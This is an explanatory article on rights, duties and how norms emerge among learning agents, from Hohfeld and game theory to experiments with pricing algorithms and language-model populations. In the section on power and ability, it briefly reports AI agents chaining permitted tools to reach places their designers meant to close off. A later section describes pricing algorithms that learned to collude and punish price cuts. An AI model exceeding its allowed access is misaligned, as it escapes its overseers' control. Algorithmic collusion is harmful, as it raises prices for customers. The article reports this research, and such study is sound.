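# Rights, Duties and the Emergence of Norms among Learning Agents

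## Rights, duties and learning agents

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and changes how it chooses based on experience. The term covers the simulated players in a biologist's model, programs that learn from rewards, and software built on large language models (programs trained to produce text) that keeps notes from one task to the next. When such agents interact repeatedly, they often settle into patterns that resemble rules, such as leaving alone what another agent has taken or punishing an agent that breaks a rule. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and lawyers study how these patterns arise, and they disagree about whether the words "right" and "duty" apply to them.

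Suppose two software agents, A and B, share a computer with a single graphics processor, and each has a job to run every hour. A job finishes if it has the processor to itself, but if two run at once, both crash. The company operating the agents gives them a shared folder and a rule. An agent that needs the processor writes a file with its name into the folder, and the other agent stays off the processor until the first deletes the file. The software does not enforce this rule, so B can start a job while A's file is there, or even delete the file. Real systems use similar devices. In February 2026 Anthropic described a set-up in which several copies of its model Claude worked side by side, each claiming a task by writing a text file into a common directory. Unlike in the example, if two copies tried to claim the same task, the synchronisation procedure forced the second to pick another.

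### Three questions in one

Suppose that after some weeks B never starts a job while A's file is in place, and A treats B's files the same way. An observer who says that the two agents hold each other to rights and duties is treating three separate questions as one.

One question is whether A and B behave as if they had rights and duties. The computer's logs give direct evidence, since they record whether B stays off the computer and what A does when B doesn't. A's response matters because B might stay off only because it has no work at that hour.

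Another question is whether B really owes it to A to keep off. The answer depends on the kind of right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) separates moral rights, which rest on moral reasons, from legal rights, which derive from a society's laws, and from customary rights, which exist by local convention. A settled habit between two programs might be enough for one kind of right but fall well short of another.

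The remaining question is who is accountable if B crashes A's job. May anyone blame or sue B, or does the complaint go to the company? An agent can have a duty without being answerable for breaching it, like a person who breaks a promise because someone drugged her. Having rights doesn't require being answerable either. Most people think that an infant has a right against torture, though nobody holds an infant to account.

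The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld warned against this kind of confusion in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). He insisted on separating legal relations from the physical and mental facts that bring them about. His example was the word "contract", which lawyers used sometimes for the agreement between two people and sometimes for the obligation that the law attaches to it. A's file is likewise a physical fact, distinct from what B owes because of it.

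Engineers sometimes use "right" and "duty" more loosely still. In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo (2023) use "duty" for a task that a program must complete and "right" for a task that it may choose to complete, such as recharging its battery. These definitions work for planning software, but they leave open whether anyone else owes the program anything.

### Hohfeld's scheme

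Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "right" for four different things. He paired each with a correlative, which is the same relation described from the other party's side. The table below uses the current names; Hohfeld wrote "privilege" for liberty and "no-right" for no-claim. The examples treat the company's rule as binding only to show how the scheme works.

| A has | B has | Meaning | Example |
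|---|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | B must do, or not do, something for A | A's file stands, so B must keep off the processor |
| a liberty | a no-claim | A has no duty to B to refrain | A may run its job, and B has no claim that A should not |
| a power | a liability | A can change what B must or may do | By writing a file when the processor is free, A puts B under a duty to keep off |
| an immunity | a disability | B cannot change A's position | B's deleting A's file does not end A's claim |

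People most often miss the distinction between a claim and a liberty. When the folder is empty, A and B are both at liberty to take the processor, and neither has a claim that the other should hold back. If A takes it first, B loses an hour, but A has breached no duty to B. Hohfeld's example was a shrimp salad whose owners give someone permission to eat it without agreeing not to interfere. If he eats it, he violates nobody's rights, and if one of the owners holds the dish so tightly that he can't, she doesn't violate his.

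"Liability" also has a narrower sense here than in everyday legal talk, where it usually means having to pay for damage. A citizen on the jury roll has no duty to serve until a court summons her, but she is already liable to serve in Hohfeld's sense, because someone has the power to give her that duty.

A power differs from the ability to do something. B can delete A's file but has no power to cancel A's claim by doing so. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) model this mismatch with an owner who leaves goods with a broker and instructs the broker to sell them. If the broker goes bankrupt before the sale, it loses the power to sell the goods but is still able to, because it still has them. If a creditor then seizes the goods, the broker still has a duty to sell them but no longer can. They cite a July 2026 episode involving OpenAI's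 agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a sign that the mismatch matters in practice, since agents with permission to use certain tools may chain the tools' effects and reach places their designers meant to close off.

Familiar rights are usually bundles of these elements. Owning a computer includes a liberty to use it and a claim that others leave it alone. It also includes powers to waive that claim, give it up or transfer it, and an immunity against others doing any of these things on the owner's behalf. A's hold on the processor is a smaller bundle. A can release B by deleting the file, but the company's rule does not let A sell its hour to a third agent.

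### Duties owed to someone

The duty that corresponds to a claim is a directed duty, which May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines as one that an agent owes to some party, whom the agent would wrong by violating it. Other duties are not owed to anyone in particular. On a common view, affluent people ought to give to charity, and a rich person who gives nothing acts wrongly but wrongs no particular person. Someone who breaks a promise, by contrast, wrongs the person to whom she made it. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the difference matters in practice after a breach, when the party who was owed the duty is the proper one to receive apology and redress and has the power to forgive.

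It is unclear whether B owes its restraint to the company, which made the rule, or to A, which benefits from it. Hayward (2013), in *On Prepositional Duties*, separates the "whence" of a duty, the authority that issued it, from its "whither", the second party to whom it is owed. B might owe obedience to the company and nothing to A. A duty can mention a party without being owed to that party, so the rule's reference to other agents' files does not settle whether B owes A anything. For example, the company could order B to send A a report every morning, and B might still owe that duty only to the company.

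Philosophers call this the direction problem, and May discusses three answers to it. Under a control theory, a duty is owed to whoever can waive or enforce it; under a demand theory, to whoever has standing to demand its performance; and under an interest theory, to whoever's interests it serves. If only the company can release B from the rule, B owes the duty to the company under the control theory. Under the interest theory, B owes it to A, provided that a program has interests, which is part of the dispute over who can hold a right. Hayward doubts that any neutral analysis of the phrase "duty to" could decide between theories of this kind, and treats the choice as a substantive ethical question. The link between wronging someone and owing them a duty is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cornell's argument that a person who overhears a lie, acts on it and comes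 to harm has been wronged by the liar, though the liar owed honesty to someone else.

### Payoffs, equilibria and two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms for the question about behaviour. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. It may represent offspring in a biological model, preference in an economic one and reward in a program. A strategy is a way of choosing. A set of strategies, one for each agent, is an equilibrium if no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy. The full term is Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

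Suppose that A and B could share the processor by one of two rules: they could go by the files, or by the clock, with A running in even hours and B in odd ones. If both follow the same rule, each gets a payoff of 2. If they follow different rules, their jobs collide and each gets 0. This is a coordination game because the agents do best by matching and can match in more than one way. Both going by the files is one equilibrium, and both going by the clock is another. The payoffs are the same in each, so the agents have no payoff-based reason to prefer either.

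The disk creates a different problem. Every job leaves temporary files on it, and clearing them up reduces the agent's payoff by 1. An agent's next job is worth 4 if the other agent has cleared up and 1 if it has not. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B clears up | B leaves the files |
|---|---|---|
| **A clears up** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A leaves the files** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by leaving its files, and the same holds for B. In the only equilibrium, both leave their files and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cleared up. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists label the payoffs T for leaving when the other clears up, R for both clearing up, P for both leaving and S for clearing up alone, and define the game by the ordering T > R > P > S. They usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two agents cannot do better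 by taking turns exploiting each other. Here that average is 2 and R is 3. The table describes a single encounter. Agents that expect to meet again can make each choice depend on earlier ones, so they have many more than two strategies.

For large populations biologists use a stricter idea than equilibrium. Write π(x | y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. Following the biologist John Maynard Smith, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy σ as evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two conditions holds:

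- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that a rare newcomer does worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself; or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that the newcomer does equally well at first but falls behind when newcomers start to meet each other.

Leaving the files passes the test, since 1 > 0. Clearing up fails it, because a lone agent that leaves its files among agents that clear up gets 4 while they get 3. In the coordination game both rules pass. The second condition matters in a game where two users of a new method get 2 each and every other pairing gives each agent 1. A population that uses only the old method is in equilibrium, since a lone agent that switches gains nothing. But once a few agents using the new method meet each other, they get more than everyone else and the method spreads.

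### Three kinds of learner

How a population reaches a stable state depends on how its members learn and can't be inferred from stability alone. Research on norms uses three main kinds of learner.

In evolutionary models, more successful strategies spread. Each agent keeps its strategy until it copies another's. It picks a member of the population at random, compares their payoffs from the last round and, if the other did better, switches with a probability proportional to the difference. Under the standard equation for this process, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's next share of the population equals its present share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If half of a large population of agents like A and B clear up, half leave, and all are paired at random, those that clear up average 1.5, those that leave average 2.5, and the population averages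 2. The share that clears up falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent in one step and to about 24 percent in the next.

In such models, copying cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so a population in which every agent clears up would stay that way until some accident introduced an exception. The result also depends on who meets whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Nowak and May in which agents on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours. Cooperation died out within a few generations when T was 2.8 and R was 1.1, but cooperators and defectors continued to coexist when T was 1.2 and the other payoffs were unchanged.

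A reinforcement learner learns from its own rewards. It observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions. Its aim, in the formulation of *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), is to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. One basic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

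Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is the highest estimate for any action in the new state s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If A's estimate for clearing up is 3, but B leaves its files and A receives 0, then with α at 0.1 and future rewards left out, the estimate drops to 2.7. The agents pass nothing to each other, and A can discover an action that no agent has used before by trying actions at random. But B is learning at the same time, so A's estimates are based on behaviour that B has already begun to change.

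Language-model agents can learn through changes to the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters set by training, or to the harness. The harness consists of the standing instructions, stored memory, skill files and control code around the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, explain why agents in use mostly learn through the harness. Retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and training it on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode its general abilities. A note stored in the harness takes effect at once. After a crash, B might store the line "check the folder before starting a job". Its model would be unchanged, but B would behave differently for as long as the line stayed in its memory and B retrieved it.

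An agent can lose such lessons when its tasks change. Chen and colleagues gave an agent with frozen weights a run of tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing details, then a run in which every detail was present and needless questions lowered its score. A method that rewrites the agent's standing instructions raised its success on the first kind of task by 15.5 percentage points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained by the end of the second run. An agent that learns a rule of conduct from one set of partners could presumably lose it in the same way when it moves on to another.

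Retraining stores the lesson in the model's weights, so the agent no longer needs a note. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines stored records with retraining. It trains small additions to the model's weights on selected records of past experience, then compares the retrained model without those records to the original model with them. It removes the records from memory only if the retrained model reaches a minimum score and comes close enough to the original or beats it. If a skill fails this test, the agent keeps consulting its records for that skill.

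## What separates a norm from a mere regularity

A regularity is a pattern of behaviour that most members of a group show, whatever its cause. B's habit of staying off the processor while A's file is in the folder is a regularity. It suggests a norm between the two agents only if B keeps to it because of how A would react, and not merely because of its instructions or timetable. Researchers have proposed several definitions to distinguish norms from mere regularities, but they disagree about whether to look at what agents believe, how many of them conform or how they treat each other.

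### Preferences and expectations

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), started from coordination problems like the choice between going by the files and going by the clock. On his definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform; and
- everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it.

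These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis's final version allows a few exceptions to each "everyone". A convention needs no enforcement, since an agent that departs from it fails to coordinate with the others. Clearing up the shared disk can't be a convention in this sense, because each agent does better by leaving its files even when the other clears up.

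In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Because this preference is conditional, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it.

Such a norm can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose an agent that has cleared up deducts 2 points from a partner that has not, without losing any itself. An agent that leaves the files while its partner clears up then earns 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would earn by clearing up too. If neither clears up, neither punishes, and an agent that switched to clearing up alone would still drop from 1 to 0. Both clearing up and both leaving the files are therefore equilibria.

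Both definitions are hard to apply to software. A Q-learner, for example, stores estimates of future reward but not what its partner expects of it.

### Adoption thresholds and represented rules

Many computer scientists avoid the question of beliefs by declaring that a norm has emerged once a fixed share of agents has adopted a behaviour. A common threshold is 90 percent, which Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, trace to Kittock, but Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, report thresholds from 35 to 100 percent. The choice of threshold can decide the result. Troitzsch (2018), in *Can Lawlike Rules Emerge without the Intervention of Legislators?*, simulated 200 drivers who started on random sides of the road and could switch after meeting an oncoming car. One run ended with 152 on the right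 and 48 on the left, so driving on the right would count as a norm at a threshold of 35 percent but not at 90 percent.

Counting the agents that conform also doesn't show why they do. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge a stricter usage, in which a norm imposes an obligation and breaking it risks punishment, while a convention imposes no obligation. They add that researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and they themselves use "norm" when describing a model without punishment.

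The cognitive scientist Rosaria Conte and her colleagues wanted agents to represent the rule in their minds. *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* (Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013), which Conte co-wrote, describes agents that recognise norms, represent them and act on those representations. These agents can distinguish a penalty alone from one that also tells them the act broke a norm. In simulations cited in the paper, norms spread faster and took fewer resources to uphold when penalties included this message.

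Troitzsch used a design of this kind to study theft. His simulated agents own property, and they can steal, beg, give alms and punish thieves. An agent that is offended or pleased by an act sends messages to nearby agents, which store them in counters. Each agent uses its counters to calculate how salient a norm is to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. One term in the formula is (C − V)/(C + V), where C is the number of times the agent has kept the norm and V the number of times it has broken it, so an agent that kept the norm eight times and broke it twice gets 0.6. Other terms cover what the agent has seen others do and how often others have rebuked it. Whether the agent steals then depends on a weighted mix of these saliences and an individual drive that is strongest in the poorest agents.

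Two of the candidate norms, "Thou shalt not steal" and "Property is theft", compete. Over 96 runs with varied settings, the first had a mean salience of 0.64 and the second 0.27. In one run, the salience of the rule against theft began at about 0.46 for most agents. The population split into two clusters around day 24, and about 20 days later the clusters had merged at about 0.67. The rule was stronger when more neighbours could observe and comment.

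A represented rule can explain why a poor agent passes up a theft that would benefit it. Troitzsch knew where to look for such rules because he wrote the candidate rules and their counters into the agents, but nobody has labelled the parts of a language model that way.

### Patterns that a community maintains

Biologists and philosophers who study animals face a similar problem, since they can't ask a chimpanzee what it believes others expect. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a "normative regularity" without reference to any particular mental capacity, as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained when individuals keep to it because of how others react to conformity and nonconformity, and not merely because they copy each other. The reaction may be punishment by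 a bystander, retaliation by the victim, praise, or continued inclusion in the group. It need not be deliberate. If animals avoid an odd-behaving neighbour merely because it startles them, their avoidance still gives it a reason to conform.

Westra and colleagues use an experiment on captive chimpanzees to illustrate how to look for social maintenance. The dominant female in one group had learned to trade a certain token for a piece of carrot. Most of her subordinates discovered that they could trade another token for a grape, which they preferred, but they kept choosing the carrot token. Westra and colleagues suggest offering the subordinates the choice in private. If they then chose the grape token, social pressure had probably been maintaining the pattern.

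### Three tests

Anagnou and Salge adapt this definition to artificial agents and break social maintenance into three measurable properties. The agents must interact, meaning that each agent's actions can affect what the others do. Each must have a stake, which is something it acts as if it cares about. The agents must also be able to affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment. A researcher can establish a stake from behaviour alone by threatening the supposed stake and observing whether the agent changes what it does.

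They also require multiple equilibria, meaning that different communities in similar conditions must be able to settle on different patterns. Their evidence that human norms are arbitrary in this way includes a survey of sharecropping in over 300 Indian villages. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why landowners and labourers share the crop, but not how they divide it. Nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones.

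The definition yields three tests:

1. **Regularity.** Check whether variation in the behaviour shrinks across the population.
2. **Social maintenance.** Remove the means by which the agents affect each other's stakes. If the pattern disappears, they were maintaining it. If it persists, find out whether the same community maintained it earlier, since people may keep a rule after its enforcement has lapsed.
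3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times from similar starting conditions and see whether it settles on different patterns.

Anagnou and Salge call a pattern that passes all three an axiomatic norm.

### A waterhole, a speed race and a price war

Westra and colleagues imagine a dry landscape in which every animal drinks at the same waterhole. This is a regularity, but an animal that had never met another would drink there too, so the pattern fails the maintenance test. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding, because the surroundings alone produce the conformity.

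High-frequency traders, who profit by reacting to price changes milliseconds before their rivals, are a harder case. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No firm would pay for such speed if it had no competitors, and each firm's speed affects the others' profits, so Anagnou and Salge accept that the pattern is socially maintained. But it does not meet the requirement of multiple equilibria. A market of slow firms would last only until one of them invested in speed, because the others have no way to punish it. Every such market therefore moves towards the technical limit on speed unless someone changes the trading rules, for example by processing orders in batches. Anagnou and Salge call this kind of pattern social scaffolding.

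Pricing algorithms pass all three tests. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learners in a simulated market, each choosing among 15 prices and remembering only the previous round. With costs at 1, competition would give a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. The economists measured the result by the profit gain:

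Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. There were 1,000 sessions for each set of learning parameters, and nearly all settled into stable behaviour, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds. The average profit gain ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the parameters.

High prices alone would not show that the algorithms were maintaining them. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms that could not remember past actions, and so could not punish price cuts, also kept prices up, probably because they had failed to learn a better strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round and observed how the other responded. From a shared price of 1.78, the other algorithm cut its own price by about 13 percent in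 the next round, and both then climbed back to the old price, usually within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the economists trained algorithms without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse grid of prices alone would produce. This comes close to the maintenance test, but it shows that the pattern fails to form without punishment, not that an established pattern would collapse without it.

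The outcomes also varied between sessions with identical settings. Only a little over a quarter ended with both algorithms charging the same constant price, and that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. In the rest, the two prices differed, or moved in cycles, or both.

A's and B's file rule is a weaker candidate for a norm. The company gave both agents the rule, and B seems to be obeying the company, since it would presumably keep off the processor even if A could neither notice a breach nor respond to one. Fresh copies with the same instructions would presumably also go by the files every time. This judgment could change if the company supplied only an empty folder and some pairs settled on the files while others went by the clock.

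Under the requirement of multiple equilibria, a ban on theft would count as social scaffolding if every community of similar agents came to punish theft. This is awkward because Westra and colleagues name prohibitions of theft among the standard examples that any definition should cover. Troitzsch's simulation may be such a case, since the rule against theft ended up more salient than its rival in all 96 runs. The speed race can arguably be excluded without this requirement, because a fast trading firm acts as it would have done without a slow rival, whereas a pricing algorithm lowers its price because its rival did. On this view, social maintenance is enough for a norm, and multiple equilibria show only that the norm could have been different.

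### Language models that follow the majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a version of his experiment on small models from four families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed the model scripted answers from up to nine supposed earlier participants, then asked for its own. For factual questions, they used only those that the model answered correctly when alone. One model answered "Peterhouse" when asked alone for the oldest college in Cambridge, but "King's College" after all the scripted participants had given that answer.

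All the models conformed to some extent, especially on questions where they had been less confident. When the scripted speakers gave varied wrong answers, adding more speakers had little effect on the model tested, so agreement among the speakers mattered more than the dialogue format. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the larger frontier models tested all conformed too, though hardly at all when the majority's answer was far from their own. Ten other participants often had no more effect than five.

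Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others who might know better, from normative conformity, in which people follow others to gain approval or avoid conflict. The two are hard to separate when a question has a correct answer, so Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question that had none. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 that had to choose which of two fruits to display, that it privately preferred one, and that the colleagues it had consulted preferred the other. They then changed the prompt one sentence at a time.

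Four of the six models sided with the colleagues more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. One of these was GPT-5.1, which had barely responded to the named ballot. Five also conformed more when the colleagues knew more about the room because they had seen it. The models therefore respond to descriptions of social consequences as well as to evidence.

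Even so, Anagnou and Salge deny that the conformity in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is a norm. The scripted speakers are lines of text that the model can't affect and that can't reward or punish it, so there is no maintenance to remove. The colleagues in the fruit experiment can't reward or punish the model either, because the performance review never takes place. Asch's confederates also followed a script, but they were people in the same room who could think less of the participant. Anagnou and Salge call the models' conformity an emulated regularity because the models reproduce from human text what human communities maintained, but no community of models has enforced it.

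### Where a model's stakes come from

The fruit experiment suggests that the models have stakes a norm could act on. Anagnou and Salge distinguish two sources of stakes. Researchers can load a stake through the prompt, for example by telling an agent to end the game with as many points as possible. A loaded stake lasts only while that text is in the model's context. Emulated stakes come from training and persist from one conversation to the next. A model trained on human writing may act as if approval mattered to it, and further training on human ratings may make it act as if pleasing the user mattered.

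Where a stake comes from affects what an experiment can show. In the naming game, language-model agents earn points by choosing the same word. The researchers supply that stake, so the results show that models can sustain a norm but not which norms they would form unprompted. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may be told only to "get a good deal", and its training will largely determine how it weighs that against being helpful to the seller. The tests apply in the same way whatever the stake's source. Calvano and colleagues programmed their algorithms to pursue profit, but the price war still counts as maintenance because each algorithm could hurt the other's profit.

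The evidence for emulated stakes is uneven. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which language models chose between product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries written by people and by models. The language models favoured model-written texts more often than human judges did, although nothing in the prompt rewarded this. In a survival simulation, agents that had learned only that they would die if their energy ran out often abandoned tasks that meant crossing a lethal zone, but they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

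Conformity is open to a similar doubt. Zhu and colleagues found that conformity dropped when they replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence reporting that all earlier participants had chosen that answer. The sentence describes the same majority, so part of the effect seems to come from repeated words rather than concern with the group. Bito and colleagues provide better evidence of a social stake because they changed the stated consequences while keeping the number of voices the same. A stronger test would put the same models in a group whose members could actually reward or penalise dissent.

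Anagnou and Salge agree that training is a form of social maintenance, since people reward the answers they prefer, but point out that this maintenance ends when training does. After that, a model's habit of pleasing users counts as socially maintained only if those around it respond to lapses and the model changes its behaviour as a result.

### The missing "ought"

Many theories hold that an agent grasps a norm only if it distinguishes what happens from what ought to happen. Critics of the behavioural approach object that a definition without this distinction leaves out what makes something a norm. A group might reliably punish a behaviour even though none of its members thinks it is wrong.

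Anagnou and Salge reply that finding a norm and explaining it are separate steps. A researcher who begins by looking for human-like thought will miss any norm that works differently, and will tend to stop looking once they have either found such thought or failed to find it. Westra and colleagues cite the precedent of research on animal culture, which in the 1990s was stuck on whether animals could teach and imitate as humans do. The research advanced once biologists identified traditions from behaviour and investigated the mechanisms afterwards.

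This is a good reason to start with behaviour, but it doesn't show that researchers will later find an "ought". For the pricing algorithms, researchers can complete the second step. Each algorithm consists of a rule for choosing prices and a table of 3,375 profit estimates, one for each of 15 prices after each of 225 combinations of past prices. Nothing in the table marks a price cut as wrong rather than unprofitable. Bicchieri would find no norm here, because neither algorithm has beliefs about what the other expects, but Anagnou and Salge count this as a clear case of one.

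The behavioural definition is enough for a regulator who wants to predict what the algorithms will do or break up their collusion, but not for someone who wants to blame an algorithm for cutting its price, because blame seems to require that the algorithm could have seen the cut as wrong. Even if the algorithm did see the cut as wrong, that would not settle whether the norm binds anyone. For example, two human price-fixers may sincerely regard undercutting as a betrayal, but their customers have no reason to agree.

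## How learning agents settle on a convention

Suppose the company runs hundreds of agents like A and B. Each hour it pairs them at random and gives each pair one processor to share. The agents can go by the files or by the clock, and the company doesn't tell them which. An agent can see what its earlier partners did, but not what its next partner will do. All the agents can still end up going by the files, even though no leader chose that rule and the clock would have worked as well.

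### Why an early lead grows

Let two agents that follow the same rule gain 100 points each, and two that follow different rules lose 50 each. If a share p of the population goes by the files, an agent's expected payoffs are:

- going by the files: 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50
- going by the clock: 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p

The files yield more points than the clock once p exceeds one half. At exactly one half, both rules yield 25 points, so an agent has no reason to prefer either. When p is 60 percent, the files yield 40 points and the clock yields 10. If some agents switch in response and p reaches 80 percent, the files yield 70 points and the clock loses 20, so the incentive to switch to the files grows as more agents use them.

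An even split is therefore a fragile equilibrium, and chance usually disrupts it immediately. If 24 agents each choose by tossing a fair coin, the probability of a 12–12 split is only about 16 percent.

Agents don't observe p, so they estimate it from the partners they remember. An agent that met three file-users in its last five rounds will estimate p as 0.6. If the true share is 0.4, an agent will meet three or more file-users in five rounds about 32 percent of the time, so the less common rule can spread by chance, especially early on.

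With more than two options, the most common one is always the best choice, even without a majority, because an option's average payoff is 150 times its share of the population minus 50. If ten options start with a tenth of the population each, agents lose 35 points on average whichever one they choose. An option breaks even only when a third of the population uses it.

### Learning from many partners

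*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) is an early account of how learning agents could reach a shared rule. Each agent repeatedly plays the same game with different members of the population and learns its own policy from these encounters. Sen and Airiau were most interested in games where several combinations of actions give the same best payoff, so that payoffs alone can't determine which one the agents settle on. In their model, norms can emerge from the agents' experience without an authority to enforce them. They also studied populations of different sizes, populations that mixed different kinds of learner, and societies divided into groups.

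They called this process social learning to distinguish it from learning through repeated play against the same partner. The difference affects whether a rule spreads. Suppose that 24 agents formed 12 permanent pairs and each pair was equally likely to settle on the files or the clock. The chance that all 12 would choose the same rule is 1 in 2,048, so the population would almost certainly lack a shared convention even though each pair had one that worked. When partners change, an agent that learned to go by the clock soon meets one that goes by the files, and both lose points. What an agent learns from one partner also affects how it treats the next, so a rule that works for one pair can spread.

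### Twenty-four agents and ten names

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether language-model agents would do the same. They used the naming game, in which two players try to pick the same name without conferring. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three of Meta's Llama models. The researchers queried the model for every choice.

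In each round, a program drew two agents at random. Each agent received a list of ten letters in a newly shuffled order and a record of its last five rounds, showing its own choices, its partners' choices and the points. Both agents earned 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The instructions were to maximise one's own points in a game against a single "Player 2". They did not mention a population, so no agent could aim for agreement across the group.

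The populations still settled on a single letter. At first, several letters were about equally common and most rounds ended in a mismatch. Then one letter pulled ahead and quickly displaced the rest. With three of the four models, the population shared one letter by about the 15th population round (a unit of time that scales with the number of agents). Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further trials with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

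### A bias that single agents don't show at first

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, whereas they would have settled on each about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. This is partly because agents preferred some letters from the start. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had any memory, and their populations always settled on "A".

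Ashery and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories to choose between the letters Q and M 10,000 times. The agents picked M 5,079 times, which is consistent with choosing at random. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on M, which Ashery and colleagues call a collective bias.

The bias comes from how the agents respond to their early rounds. In its second round, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always chose whatever its first partner had chosen. In the third round, agents favored M. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. An agent with the same record but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 percent of the time. The two figures would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. By the third round, M's overall share of choices had risen to about 56 percent, and from then on agents met M more often in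 successful rounds.

Calling the individual agents unbiased is therefore slightly misleading. They have no preference when their memory is empty, but they do after certain histories. A researcher could find this preference by testing a single agent with those histories, but the test would not directly show how often each history occurs in a population, and so which letter wins. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause the preference, since a version of Llama 3.1 that wasn't fine-tuned also developed a lopsided one by its second round.

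The evidence is also weaker for some models and letters. Claude populations settled on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven about 8 percent of the time. With the letters F and J, Llama 3 populations split 24 to 16, and a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven about 27 percent of the time.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in which every agent agreed on one letter and remembered nothing else, and added agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest committed minority that switched the whole population to its letter. In the table below, M is the stronger letter, the one populations tended to choose when they started from scratch.

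| Model | Agents in total | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five and were run only three times per condition, so the rows are not strictly comparable. An earlier laboratory experiment with human groups put the tipping point at 25 percent.

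By the calculation above, a new name pays only if more than half the population uses it, but a smaller minority can win because agents judge by small samples. Suppose that each ordinary agent copies the majority of its last five partners. If 20 percent of the population is committed to the new name, about 6 percent of the ordinary agents will have met three or more committed agents in those five rounds. They switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. If c is the committed share and f(p) is the probability that at least three of five partners use the new name when a share p does, the process can stop only where

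p = c + (1 − c) f(p)

In a large population, once c exceeds about 17 percent, the only solution left is p = 1, where everyone uses the new name.

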